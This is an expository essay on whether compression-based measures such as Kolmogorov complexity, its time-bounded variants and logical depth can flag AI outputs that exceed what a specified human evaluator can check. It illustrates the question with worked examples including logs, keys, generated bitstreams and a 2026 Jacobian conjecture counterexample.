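# Measuring when AI outputs exceed what a human evaluator can compress or check

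## Compressing an output and checking it are different tasks

AI systems produce proofs, programs and plans that somebody has to accept or reject. For a long time this was manageable because the people who set the tasks also knew the answers. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is ending and describes a "post-comprehension regime" in which people can no longer reliably write questions hard enough for the best models, confirm the reference answers, or evaluate a whole solution. The practical problem is to detect when a particular judge cannot reliably evaluate a particular output.

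Having a short description of an output is neither necessary nor sufficient for a person to judge soundly whether it is correct. Algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded independently in the 1960s, measures the information in a single object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Its appeal is that it seems to offer a number for each output without anyone having to read it. In experiments on human judgement, researchers instead give people outputs and record how often they judge them correctly, how much they disagree and what resources the checking takes.

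### Naming the evaluator, the budget and the question

Calling an output "too complex" is meaningful only if we specify who is judging it, what resources they may use and what they want to know. The evaluator is the person or group judging the output, with stated knowledge, tools and time. The budget is the time, money or computation they may use on one output. Marro and colleagues include both in their definitions. Their verifier is an agent with a budget B and a procedure that takes a question, an answer and alleged evidence of an error, and returns a verdict of upheld, rejected or unresolved. They define correctness relative to the verifier and the budget, and accept that a more capable verifier might find errors that a weaker one misses.

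Whether an output can be checked depends as much on the question being asked as on the reader. Marro and colleagues give the example of a 50-page proof. A reader may be unable to confirm that the whole proof is valid, but the same reader can often decide whether one disputed step in it follows from the step before.

A usable specification might give two professional Go engineers who have never seen the codebase ninety minutes each, with a debugger and no AI assistant, to decide whether a patch can ever charge a customer twice. They may pass at most one in twenty faulty patches and reject at most one in ten sound ones. Changing any of these conditions can change the result. With a group, the specification also needs a rule for combining verdicts. In the protocol of Marro and colleagues, a panel of AI judges decides when it is unanimous, and human adjudicators decide when it is not. The specification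 also needs a rule for when time runs out. Evaluators who must answer yes or no will guess, and their guesses will look like judgements in the data. Letting them answer "unresolved" records which cases they could not decide.

### Four outputs

Compressing an output means finding a shorter description from which someone can rebuild or predict it. Checking it means deciding, within the budget and at a stated error rate, whether it is correct or acceptable.

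Take a server log of 50,000 lines, one for each second, all reading "heartbeat OK" after the timestamp. One sentence describes it, and a programmer could regenerate the file from that sentence. Checking whether the log records a failure is just as easy, since a search will turn up any line that breaks the pattern. (Whether the server really was healthy is another question, and the log alone cannot settle it.)

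A random 128-bit key can't be compressed, because no rule generates it and the only way to pass it on is to write it out in full. Yet anyone with access to the lock can check the key in a second by trying it.

Now suppose a planning system recommends withdrawing from the eastern market before the end of the year. A board member can repeat that after one hearing, but whether it is good advice depends on what competitors, customers and exchange rates do over several years. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives a similar example in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*. The advice "Eat only bison and broccoli" takes a moment to state, but finding out whether the diet benefits a general population would take years.

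The last example is a 40,000-line program with many special cases and no tests. Nobody can summarise it well enough to predict what it does with an odd input, or establish that it is correct in a day's reading. Wei observes that reading code for correctness is tedious, but that test cases with ample coverage make any submission quick to check. A good test suite would therefore make this program much easier to check without changing its code, at least for the inputs the tests cover. Passing those tests would not show that the program never fails on any input.

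The log's pattern, the key and the recommendation can each be written in a line or two, but the program needs far more. A cut-off on description length that flags the program therefore passes the recommendation, which no one can check, along with the log and the key, which anyone can. Lowering the cut-off enough to flag a one-line recommendation would also flag nearly everything else. A test of how far an output can be shortened fails too, because it would flag the key, which cannot be shortened at all but can be checked by anyone with access to the lock.

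Compression sometimes helps with checking, because someone who has reduced the log to a sentence can judge the sentence. But this works only if the summary keeps the details needed to answer the question. Summarizing the 40,000 lines as "processes insurance claims" leaves out the special case where the fault may lie.

A real example is the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Levent Alpöge announced in July 2026, crediting the AI system Claude Fable with work leading to it. The conjecture held that a polynomial map must have a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume near each point, is a nonzero constant. The counterexample is a three-dimensional map that fits on three lines. To check it, one computes the determinant, which is −2 everywhere, and then evaluates the map at three different points, which all give (−1/4, 0, 0),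 so the map has no inverse. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), calls this an "extremely quick verification" of something that looks like "a massive miracle". The map has degree seven, so its determinant could have been a polynomial of degree 18, with 1,329 unwanted coefficients. All of them vanished, although a generic polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 degrees of freedom.

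Mathematicians then worked out a geometric explanation for most of the cancellation, based on multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, though Tao still had no fully satisfactory geometric reason for one step. The counterexample was therefore checked before it was compressed, and the compression was still incomplete. The check did not require a human reader. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the map in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs mechanically, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

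### Kolmogorov complexity, and what the evaluator already knows

Kolmogorov complexity makes "shortest description" exact. Fix a universal machine U, meaning a computer that can run any program, and write |p| for the length of a program p in bits. Then

K(x) = min{ |p| : U(p) = x },

which is the length of the shortest program that prints x and halts. For the log, that program is a loop and a line of text, perhaps several hundred bits against the millions in the file. For the key it is almost certainly close to the full 128 bits or above, because there are too few short programs to go round. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the bound: a random string has a chance below 2^(−c) of having a program at least c bits shorter than itself. The chance of saving even 20 bits on the key is under one in a million.

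An evaluator rarely starts from nothing. Conditional complexity,

K(x|y) = min{ |p| : U(p, y) = x },

allows for this by giving the program a second string y as free input. Let y stand for what the evaluator already knows. For an operator with a copy of the key on file, K(x|y) is tiny, since the program need only copy it out. A long proof may have a low conditional complexity for a specialist whose y contains the standard lemmas, and a high one for a student. This is the most useful thing the theory offers a measurement of human limits, because it makes the score depend on the reader.

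K(x|y) still does not fully describe a reader, because nobody can write down y for an actual person and the definition puts no limit on running time. If y contains an exact description of the lock, a few lines of code can produce the key by trying every 128-bit string until the lock opens. K(x|y) is then almost zero, although the full search would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion tries a second. Similarly, given the axioms and the statement of a theorem, a short program can list valid derivations until one ends in the theorem, even if that proof fills thousands of pages. Time-bounded versions of the measure are designed to rule out such long searches.

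*On the optimal compression of sets in PSPACE* (2011) distinguishes the shortest program that prints x from the shortest program that recognises x, meaning that it accepts x and no other string. Without a time limit, the two lengths differ by at most a constant, because one can find x by running the second program on every string in turn until it accepts one. Recognising a string is still different from checking its quality, since a program that accepts only one particular business plan doesn't help anyone decide whether the plan is good.

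### The constant that depends on the language

K(x) depends on the choice of machine or, equivalently, of programming language. The invariance theorem bounds this dependence. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that K_U(x) and K_V(x) differ by at most c for every string x. Adding an interpreter for V's language to the front of a program for V produces a program for U, so K_U(x) exceeds K_V(x) by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument holds with the machines exchanged.

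The length of an interpreter limits how much complexity estimates from two machines can differ. *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) quotes Kolmogorov's guess that estimates from reasonable machines would differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. His example was the text of *War and Peace*, which is so long that a few hundred bits are negligible.

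The recommendation's sixty characters occupy 480 bits in an ordinary eight-bit encoding, so the uncertainty in its score is about as large as the score itself. Ranking short outputs against each other is no more reliable, because if each of two scores can shift by c, the gap between them can shift by 2c.

One can even rig the result by choosing the machine. Take a universal machine V and build a machine U that prints the recommendation when its program is the single bit 1. When the program begins with 0, U drops the 0 and behaves like V. U is also universal. On U, the recommendation has a complexity of 1, and every other output has a complexity at most one bit higher than on V. *LT^2C^2* (2013) makes the general point that for any given sequence there is a machine on which its complexity is minimal. Milovanov (2026), in *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings*, uses a subtler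 machine with the same two-part design to help show that the choice of machine also matters for theory. For some universal machines, access to the set of random strings is enough to solve the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops) in polynomial time, and for others it is not.

Nobody would choose the rigged machine in good faith, but no machine is neutral. Anyone reporting a score for a short output should therefore state which language they used and give some evidence that another sensible language produces a similar score.

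Ordinary compression software has the same problem. According to *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012), its estimates of K become more accurate in direct proportion to the length of the string. *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014) puts the minimum length at about 100 symbols, which is longer than the recommendation, and gives this minimum as a reason psychologists seldom use such methods.

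### No program computes K

The constant matters less as outputs get longer, but no algorithm can compute K(x) for every x. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives the standard proof. Suppose a program M did compute it. A second program could apply M to every string in turn until it found one with complexity above some number B, and then print that string. This second program consists of M, some fixed instructions, and about 2 log B bits to state B. If M and the instructions take 1,000 bits and B is 1,100, the second program is roughly 1,020 bits long, yet it prints a string that no program of 1,100 bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so M cannot exist.

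Compressing a file still gives an upper bound on K, which can be no larger than the compressed file plus the decompressor. Lower bounds are much harder to prove. Chaitin showed, and Bédard also proves, that every consistent formal system has some limit k such that the system cannot prove of any particular string that its complexity exceeds k. As an illustration, Bédard supposes that the limit for ZFC, the usual foundation of mathematics, is about 5,000 bits. The overwhelming majority of 6,000-bit strings would then have complexity above the limit, but ZFC could not prove this for any of them.

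High scores are a weak basis for selecting outputs, because a high score shows only that one stand-in model, the compressor or language model used in place of a human evaluator, failed to find a short description. A low score is better supported, since the short description is itself the evidence. For instance, a zip program cannot shorten the binary digits of pi, though a short program can print any number of them.

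### What would justify a flag

A flag is a decision that an output is beyond what a given evaluator can reliably judge. It can be based on scores computed from the output itself or on data collected from evaluators. The scores, which use a machine or model in place of the reader, are time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, logical depth (the running time of the fastest near-shortest program), and measures that try to separate an output's regularities from its noise. The evaluator data include verdicts, disagreements, time spent, and how often evaluators catch planted errors (known mistakes that an experimenter has inserted).

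A score should be used to flag outputs only if it predicts evaluators' failures. In tests where the experimenter knows the correct verdicts, higher scores would have to go with more wrong or unresolved verdicts from the specified evaluators at the specified budget. This relation would have to hold on fresh outputs, and the score would have to predict failure better than simpler measures such as page count. Past work on complexity measures gives little reason to expect this. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Complexity Measures* (1999, last updated in 2025), complains that such quantities are "almost never related to any other variable", and points out that K is highest for random strings, so it tracks randomness rather than complication. Flagging outputs with high K per character would flag every random key, and flagging those with high total K would always miss the recommendation.

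Data from evaluators are much closer to what we want to know, but they also need interpretation. Disagreement shows that someone is wrong only when the question has a right answer, and agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems, because people with the same training can miss the same error. Measuring accuracy requires known answers, which nobody has for the outputs that most need flagging. Experimenters therefore have to test people on outputs with known answers and then argue that the results carry over to harder ones. That inference is probably the weakest step in the procedure, and collecting more verdicts on the easy outputs does not strengthen it.

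An evaluator can also fail because the output is badly written. Marro and colleagues let a critic object that an answer skips steps or leaves symbols undefined, so that nobody can verify it within the budget. If the verifier upholds the objection, it counts against the answer. The same evaluator may be able to check a better-written draft of the proof in the same ninety minutes, so a flag on the first draft doesn't establish whether the second can be checked, and the second needs its own measurement.

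## Scoring an output by its shortest description under a time limit

Once an evaluator has a description of the lock, conditional Kolmogorov complexity treats a 128-bit key as almost free, because it ignores how long the search for the key takes. A limit on running time closes this loophole. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, define the time-bounded version as

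K^t(x|y) = min{ |p| : U(p, y) prints x within t steps },

and write K^t(x) when there is no background y. Raising t admits more programs, so K^t can only fall as t grows, and it never falls below K. Unlike K, it is computable. One runs every program up to roughly the length of x for t steps each and notes the shortest that prints x. For a 1,000-bit output this means about 2^1000 programs, so nobody does it.

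The choice of t can determine the score. *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space* (2026) relies on functions f that a program can compute in time T, but whose outputs f(x) have high K^t given x when t is far below T. With T steps allowed, the code for f is enough to produce f(x) from x. Changing the programming language also matters, because an interpreter makes a program slower as well as longer.

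Leonid Levin's measure Kt, from 1984, avoids fixing t by charging for time:

Kt(x|y) = min{ |p| + ⌈log2 t⌉ : U(p, y) prints x within t steps }.

Each doubling of the running time adds one bit to the score. Searching through the 128-bit strings therefore adds about 128 bits, as much as writing the key out, so the key is no longer simple even when the lock is known. Shorter runs add very little. A million steps add 20 bits and a trillion add 40, but the difference would matter far more to an evaluator with ninety minutes than those 20 extra bits suggest.

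### Estimating the score from above

As with K, a compressed file plus its decompressor gives an upper bound on K^t if it unpacks within the time limit. To estimate K^t for a particular evaluator, one collects the texts that the evaluator knows or may consult, compresses the output by several methods with those texts as context, and keeps the shortest code that restores the output exactly. Naming the winning method adds a few bits (three for eight methods). Counting "no compression" as a method ensures that the score exceeds the output's length by at most those few bits. One should also record the decoder's running time, because the result bounds K^t only for limits at least that long.

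The simplest stand-in model is an ordinary compressor. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) applies gzip at its default settings to the raw bytes of each text and divides the compressed size by the original size. The paper does not interpret this ratio as an estimate of entropy or a proxy for text quality. Gzip is a poor way to represent an evaluator's background because it refers back only 32 kilobytes, so most of a textbook placed before the output would have no effect.

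A language model can use far more context. Arithmetic coding turns its predictions into a code, starting from the interval between 0 and 1. At each token (a word or fragment of one), the encoder divides the current interval in proportion to the model's probabilities and keeps the part that belongs to the token that actually comes next. The final width is the product of all the probabilities, and the code is a binary fraction that picks out the final interval. A decoder with the same model repeats the divisions and reads off the tokens. With background text c, the length in bits is

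L(x|c) = −Σ log2 p(x_i | c, x_1 … x_(i−1)),

plus a bit or two for rounding. A token to which the model gave probability 1/2 costs one bit, and one with probability 1/1000 costs about ten.

*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses this length as a computable upper bound on K(x|c), and treats the model, its tokenizer and the coder as part of the shared context. This convention is hard to avoid, because a model with ten billion 16-bit parameters takes 160 billion bits to write down, which would swamp the score of any single output. But leaving the model out scores the output as if the reader knew everything the model learned in training, which no human evaluator does. A proof that the model saw many times may get a very short code and still be new to the person checking it. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) uses the same kind of code length to estimate how much of a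 text a model has memorised.

The choice of compressor also strongly affects the score. *Know Your Limits* (2025) reports 2.58 bits per byte for gzip on Wikipedia text and 0.85 for compressors based on transformers, the usual design for language models. For 100 kilobytes of similar text, that is 258,000 bits against 85,000. If the cut-off fell between those two figures, the choice of compressor would determine whether the text was flagged.

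For unbounded K, we can allow for background by scoring the background and the output together and subtracting the score of the background alone. This works up to a small error, a property called symmetry of information. Under a time limit, it fails if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, a result that *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) credits to Longpré and Mocas. Suppose the background contains a 4,096-bit number and the output is its two prime factors. The factors alone describe both, since multiplying them gives the number. Subtraction therefore gives the output a score near zero, even though a program that starts from the number has to factor it.

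In practice, one should give the background to a single compressor and count the extra bits it uses to encode the output. If the best scores for two files come from different methods, the difference between those scores may not be the length of any usable code.

### A million bits from a 256-bit key

Suppose an output contains a million bits that a cryptographic generator produced from a 256-bit key. Let the generator's code take 4,000 bits, and let it finish within 2^26 steps, or about 67 million. The possible descriptions then have these lengths:

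| Description of the million bits | Length in bits |
|---|---|
| Generator code and key | 4,256 |
| Generator code and key, with Levin's charge for time | 4,282 |
| Generator code alone, for an evaluator who has the key | 4,000 |
| Best code that gzip or a language model finds without the key | about 1,000,000 |

Both K and K^t are therefore at most 4,256 when t is at least 67 million. A truly random string of the same length would almost certainly score within 20 bits of a million.

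An observer without the key cannot exploit this difference. A fast compressor that saved even 100 bits on the generator's outputs could be used to tell them from random strings, because no lossless compressor can save 100 bits on more than about one random string in 10^30. By definition, no feasible test can tell a secure generator's outputs from random strings. A language model does no better than gzip, since it can only give each next bit a probability of about one half. Knowing which generator produced the bits doesn't help without the key, and trying every key would take more than 10^51 years at a billion billion tries a second. Finzi and colleagues therefore count such data as random for an observer with limited computation.

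The key's position matters too. Goldberg and colleagues describe a source that prints a generator's output and then the seed, which is the key in this example. The file contains everything needed to reproduce it, but a predictor that reads from left to right must predict the million bits before it reaches the key. If the key came first, a predictor able to run the generator could predict every later bit correctly. An evaluator who read the last line first could also regenerate the whole file and compare.

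### Unpacking a description and finding one

The time limit in K^t covers unpacking a description but not finding one, which an evaluator must do when an output comes without an explanation. *Witness Complexity of Short Descriptions* (Buono, 2026) separates the two tasks with a game. Player A knows the string and chooses a program for it that is close to the shortest, and Player B runs the program. The game measures only B's running time and excludes A's search.

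K^t divides the work in the same way and limits only B's time. The evaluator is in A's position, with the string in hand and the program still to find. Levin's Kt has the same problem, because the 26 bits it adds for the million-bit file account for running the generator but not for searching for the key. No choice of t can therefore make K^t a correct model of an evaluator.

The score does fit an evaluator who receives the short description along with the output. If an AI system delivers a table of a million constants and the forty-line script that generated it, the evaluator can run the script, check that its output matches the table, and then judge the script instead of the table. When the script is missing, a low K^t means that a short, fast script exists, but gives no reason to think the evaluator could write it.

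### Failed compression does not show complexity

A file that lists the binary numbers in order (0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on) is easy to recognise and takes a few lines of code to print. Goldberg and colleagues point out that LZ78, a classic Lempel–Ziv compressor, nevertheless does not compress this sequence, even in the limit of infinite length. LZ78 is proven to approach the best possible rate for any source whose statistics are stable over time, but that guarantee does not cover an individual sequence like this one. A test based on LZ78 alone would therefore wrongly flag the file.

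Running more compressors would catch some of these cases. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) notes that K is upper semicomputable. This means that a program can produce a series of decreasing upper bounds that eventually reaches K(x), but nothing in the series shows when it has reached that value.

Mathematical proof can't settle the matter in general either. By Chaitin's theorem, every consistent formal system has a limit L such that it cannot prove K(s) > L for any particular string s. The argument is like the one for the uncomputability of K, except that the program searches through proofs instead of strings. It goes through all of the system's possible proofs in order until it finds one that ends in a statement of the form "K(s) > L", and then prints s. If the proof checker and instructions take 10,000 bits and L is 11,000, the whole program is less than 10,030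 bits long. If the system proved such a statement, the program would print s, so K(s) would be below 10,030 and the statement would be false. The system could also prove it false by tracing the program's run, so it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore proves no such statement for L = 11,000 or above. Adding axioms raises the limit only by making the checker longer.

Someone who knows that a string came from fair coin tosses can still be confident that its complexity is high, because nearly all strings are complex. AI outputs do not come from coin tosses, so this reasoning does not support flagging an output because attempts to compress it failed.

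Chaitin's theorem concerns K with no time limit. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) distinguishes finding a time-bounded description length from certifying randomness with no time bound. With a time limit of t steps, one can run every program of 100 bits or fewer to prove that none prints the output x, but there are about 2^101 of them. If a short program does print x, anyone can check this in t steps. This puts the question "is K^t(x) at most s?" in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have evidence that a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a form of evidence for "no" that can be checked as quickly. To report a failed compression honestly, an evaluator would name the methods and the time spent, and make no claim about descriptions that those methods could not have found.

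### One-way functions and the cost of computing K^t

Exhaustive search is infeasible, but a clever algorithm might still compute K^t quickly. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is "mildly hard on average". This means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient randomised algorithm gets K^t wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings, for all large enough n. The result holds for every polynomial time limit t(n) of at least (1+ε)n, where ε is any positive constant. Secure private-key encryption and digital signatures also exist if and only if one-way functions do.

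In one direction, Liu and Pass build a one-way function from the difficulty of computing K^t. Their function takes a number ℓ and a long string, runs the first ℓ bits of the string as a program for t steps, and returns ℓ and the program's output. This is easy to compute, but inverting it on ℓ and z means finding a program of length ℓ that prints z within t steps. Anyone who could do this reliably could try ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the first ℓ that worked would be K^t(z).

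The other direction uses the idea in the million-bit example. One-way functions make secure generators possible, and a generator's outputs have short, fast programs, while random strings do not. An algorithm that computed K^t for every string would therefore break the generator. An algorithm that is only usually right might not, since its mistakes could fall on exactly the generator's outputs, which make up at most 2^256 of the 2^1,000,000 strings in the example. Liu and Pass solve this problem with a generator that lengthens its key only slightly and keeps nearly all of the key's randomness, so it has too many outputs for the mistakes to cover.

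Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, though nobody has proved it. If they do, no efficient algorithm computes K^t reliably for all outputs. This is limited evidence about everyday estimates, because the theorem averages over uniformly random strings. The length of such a string is usually close to its K^t, as Liu and Pass note, and the hard cases are the rare strings that look random but aren't. For 1,000-bit strings, the length is within about 20 bits of K^t for all but roughly one in a million.

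*On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024) shows that one-way functions exist if and only if near-optimal compression is hard on average for at least one distribution that a fast program can sample. This result is closer to the case of AI outputs, because an AI system that writes proofs is also a fast program that samples. However, the theorem does not identify which samplers produce outputs that are hard to compress near-optimally.

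The main questions in meta-complexity, the study of how hard complexity itself is to compute, remain open. Goldberg and colleagues reported in 2026 that nobody knows whether computing K^t is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in NP. Nor has anyone proved that Levin's Kt lacks a polynomial-time algorithm. But Oliveira proved in 2019, with no assumption about one-way functions, that no efficient randomised algorithm computes rKt. This is a randomised version of Kt in which the program may toss coins and must print the string with probability at least two thirds. If such an algorithm existed, it could separate structured strings from random ones, and a known technique would turn it into a fast learner for small Boolean circuits. That learner would imply that some problem solvable in randomised exponential time has no small circuits. But every problem solvable in that time reduces to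 computing rKt, which would have small circuits if the algorithm existed, so the algorithm cannot exist.

*Quantum Meta-Complexity Is All You Need* (2026) extends the link with cryptography to one-way puzzles, a quantum relative of one-way functions, using the lengths of classical programs that run on a quantum machine. None of these results provides an error bar for a practical estimate. Goldberg and colleagues say that the known correspondences between prediction and compression do not yet give guarantees for actual large language models. A score of 85,000 bits for a proof is an upper bound relative to the model used, and the theory does not establish how far below it the true value lies.

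To measure decompression time, Buono reverses the roles of time and length in K^t. K^t is the length of the shortest program that produces a string within a time limit, whereas Buono's "witness complexity" is the running time of the fastest program whose length is within a constant of the shortest. If the generator's code and key are close to the shortest description of the million-bit file, the file's witness complexity is at least a million steps, the time needed to write the bits, and at most the generator's running time. The definition is more dependable than the results Buono derives from it, two of which contradict each other. According to one proposition, the witness complexity of any n-bit string is at most n plus a constant, but according to a later theorem, it exceeds any given polynomial in n for some strings. The error is in the proposition, because its proof uses a program that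 copies the string out literally, and for a compressible string that program is too long to be within a constant of the shortest.

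## Scoring an output by the computation behind it: logical depth

Buono's witness complexity is close to a much older measure, logical depth, which the physicist Charles Bennett devised in the 1970s. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) cites a 1977 paper in which Chaitin quotes Bennett's description of a deep structure as "superficially random but subtly redundant". Bennett published his own paper in 1988. He wanted to separate things that carry evidence of a long history, such as the human body, from trivially ordered or disordered things, such as a crystal or a gas. Since an AI system can use a great deal of computation to produce one output, depth looks like a natural way to find outputs that people cannot check.

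### Bennett's definition

Bennett first considered using the running time of the shortest program. Suppose, though, that the shortest program for a string runs for a year and is three bits shorter than a program that simply prints the string. A slight change to the string, or a switch to another machine, could make the print program the shorter one, and the depth would drop from a year to a fraction of a second. Bennett therefore allowed a margin of s bits, the significance level:

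depth_s(x) = min{ t : some program p with |p| ≤ K(x) + s prints x within t steps }.

If a string has a depth of one year at s = 100, every program that prints it in less than a year is more than 100 bits longer than the shortest program that does. Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, treats programs as competing explanations of the string and counts the extra bits as "ad-hoc assumptions". Explaining this string as the product of an afternoon's computation therefore takes more than 100 bits of assumptions that the shortest program does not need.

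*Algorithmic statistics* (2016) quotes the slightly different definition that Bennett finally adopted in 1988. In that definition, the depth of x is the least time in which an s-incompressible program computes x. A program is s-incompressible if its shortest description is at most s bits shorter than the program itself. Such a program may be much longer than K(x) + s if it contains random bits that are not needed to compute x.

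A string of a million zeros is shallow under either definition, because a short loop prints it about as fast as any program could. A million random bits are shallow too. No program for them is much shorter than the string, so a program that stores the bits and prints them is close to the shortest, and it also takes about a million steps. A string is deep only if it has a short program that runs slowly and no fast program that is nearly as short.

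The million bits generated from a 256-bit key are not deep if the generator's code and key together are close to the shortest description of those bits, because the generator is fast. Bennett calls an object cryptic if it is hard to compute a near-shortest program from the object itself, as it is here for a reader without the key. An evaluator who receives an unexplained output faces this difficulty too, and logical depth does not measure it.

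### The slow growth law

Bennett proved the slow growth law, under which a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with small probability.

The argument for the deterministic case is short. Suppose a fast program p prints x, and no description of p is more than s bits shorter than p. Suppose also that a fast program f, 1,000 bits long, turns x into y. Running p and then f prints y quickly. No description can shorten this combined program by much more than s + 1,000 bits, because such a description would also give a description of p more than s bits shorter than p. So y is shallow at a significance level a little above s + 1,000. The argument needs Bennett's final definition. If y is much simpler than x, the combined program may be far longer than K(y) + s, and it would then not count under the simpler definition.

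Bennett illustrates the law with a flask of sterile nutrient, which will not quickly become a bacterial culture. It will if someone adds a bacterium, but that bacterium already contained nearly all the depth of the culture. The trained weights of an AI model can have the same role. If a model produces a deep output in ten seconds from a shallow prompt, then, barring extraordinary luck, the depth was already in the weights. A high depth score would therefore be weak evidence of how much computation went into this answer.

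Depth also depends on the starting point. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, points out that an output may be deep for a system that starts from nothing and shallow for one that has kept the results of related work. In one of Sunehag's examples, a neural network is trained on the values that a chess engine's search assigns to moves, and then plays strongly without searching. Human evaluators also differ in what they have retained from related work, so a depth score must be stated relative to a background, just as K(x|y) is stated relative to y.

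### Short outputs cannot be deep at high significance

The print program for x is about |x| bits long. Once s exceeds |x| − K(x) by a small constant, that program falls within the margin, and depth drops to the time needed to print x. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013), in *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, put this time at about |x| log |x| steps on their reference machine. An output's length therefore limits the significance level at which it can be deep. The sixty-character recommendation to leave the eastern market occupies 480 bits, so any depth it has disappears by the time s reaches about 480 bits. Changing the programming language can move that threshold by hundreds of bits, so there is almost no depth to measure in an output this short.

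Semenov and colleagues recount an example from 1979 that runs into this limit. Leonard Adleman noted that the largest prime factor of 2^136 + 1 has a short description, the one just given, but takes a lot of work to reconstruct from it. The factor is 373,200,722,470,799,764,577, which fits in 69 bits. A factoring program in any ordinary language is longer than that, so the best program for this number is probably the one that prints it. (The work has also shrunk since 1979, and a laptop now factors 2^136 + 1 in under a second.)

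For long outputs there is a wide range between K(x) and |x|, and depth can be very sensitive to where s falls in that range. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi construct a sequence of strings, each one bit longer than the last, for which raising s by a single bit reduces the depth by an amount that grows faster than any computable function of the string's length. This happens because the shortest program for an n-bit string can run for an incomputably long time, while the print program is quick and at most about n bits longer. Depth has to fall from the first running time to the second in about n one-bit increases of s, so at least one of them must produce a huge drop. A depth figure therefore can't be interpreted without its significance level, and it should be reported with the figures for neighbouring levels.

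### Computational depth

Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, in *Computational Depth*, fix the running time instead and measure depth in bits:

computational depth at time t = K^t(x) − K(x).

Computational depth at time t is the difference K^t(x) − K(x). Under the simpler of the two definitions above, logical depth at significance s is the first time t at which this difference is at most s bits.

The two measures also correspond if we define depth by probability, as Bennett did at one stage. Let P(x) be the probability that a machine prints x when its program is a series of random coin tosses. The depth of x at significance s is then the earliest time t by which the programs that have printed x and finished account for at least a 2^(−s) share of P(x). *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008) uses the fact that the shortest program that prints x within time t contributes 2^(−K^t(x)) to P(x) on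 its own. Since P(x) is within a constant factor of 2^(−K(x)), a computational depth of 20 bits at time t guarantees that the logical depth is at most t at a significance slightly above 20.

The computational depth of the generated file depends heavily on t. At 67 million steps, K^t is at most 4,256 bits, so the depth is no more than that and probably close to zero. If no short description can produce the file within two million steps, then K^t at that limit is about a million bits and the depth is over 995,000. Sunehag suggests that the length of the best description within a work budget is one way to interpret the complexity a human observer experiences. On that interpretation, K^t is the quantity to compare with human judgements, and subtracting K(x) adds a term that nobody can compute. In practice one would have to subtract an upper bound on K(x) from an upper bound on K^t, and the result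 would be neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true difference.

Deep strings are plentiful in absolute terms. Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues consider the n-bit strings that no program of n − 2 bits or fewer can print within 2^n steps, which make up more than half of all n-bit strings. If these are sorted alphabetically, a program can identify any of the first 2^(n/2) by its place in the list, so K is at most about n/2 plus a multiple of log n, while K^t at t = 2^n is at least n − 1. For n = 1,000, this gives 2^500 strings with a computational depth of nearly 500 bits, less a logarithmic term. These strings are meaningless, and they are deep because of their position in a list that takes an extremely long time to compile.

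One of their theorems does relate depth to the cost of processing an output. Take a checking program that runs in polynomial time on average when each output x turns up with weight 2^(−K^t(x)). For some constant c, its running time on every single x is then at most

2^( c · [K^t(x) − K(x) + log |x|] ).

If the computational depth is zero, the bound on running time is a polynomial in the length of x, so a checker that is fast on average is fast on every shallow output. At a depth of 100 bits, the bound is at least 2^(100c), which is too large to be useful for any ordinary value of c. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect shallow outputs to be quick to check, at least for automatic checkers of this kind, but no reason to expect deep outputs to be slow to check.

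According to Bennett, it is impossible to prove that a shallow object is shallow, although one can prove that a deep object is deep with exponential effort. To prove that an output is shallow, one has to show that some fast program for it is close to the shortest. This requires a lower bound on K, and by Chaitin's theorem such bounds cannot be proved beyond a fixed limit.

Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues also define "distinguishing" depth, which is closer to the problem of checking. It compares the shortest program that prints x within a time limit with the shortest that recognises x within that limit. Suppose an evaluator has a 4,096-bit number and the output is its smaller prime factor. A few lines of code can recognise the factor by dividing the number by it and testing whether the divisor and quotient are both prime. Every known program that prints the factor quickly must contain a large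 part of it. The difference in length measures how much easier the factor is to recognise than to produce. This measure still does not cover most evaluation, because somebody has to supply the recognising program.

### The Jacobian counterexample

The 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a natural test of depth as a flag, because it was hard to find and easy to check. Human Progress' *AI Helps Disprove 87-Year-Old Mathematical Conjecture* dates the formal statement of the conjecture to Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939 and says mathematicians spent decades trying to prove it. Stephen Smale put it on a list of 18 hard problems for the twenty-first century. Yet checks in Lean, another proof-checking program, appeared the day the counterexample was announced, alongside the Isabelle proof by Ramos and colleagues.

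A blind search would almost certainly have failed to find the map. Its expanded form has whole-number coefficients between −3 and 12. A map of degree seven or less in three variables has 360 coefficients, so that range alone allows 16^360 candidates, or about 10^433. Tao also thought it "highly unlikely" that anyone could find such a polynomial by brute force.

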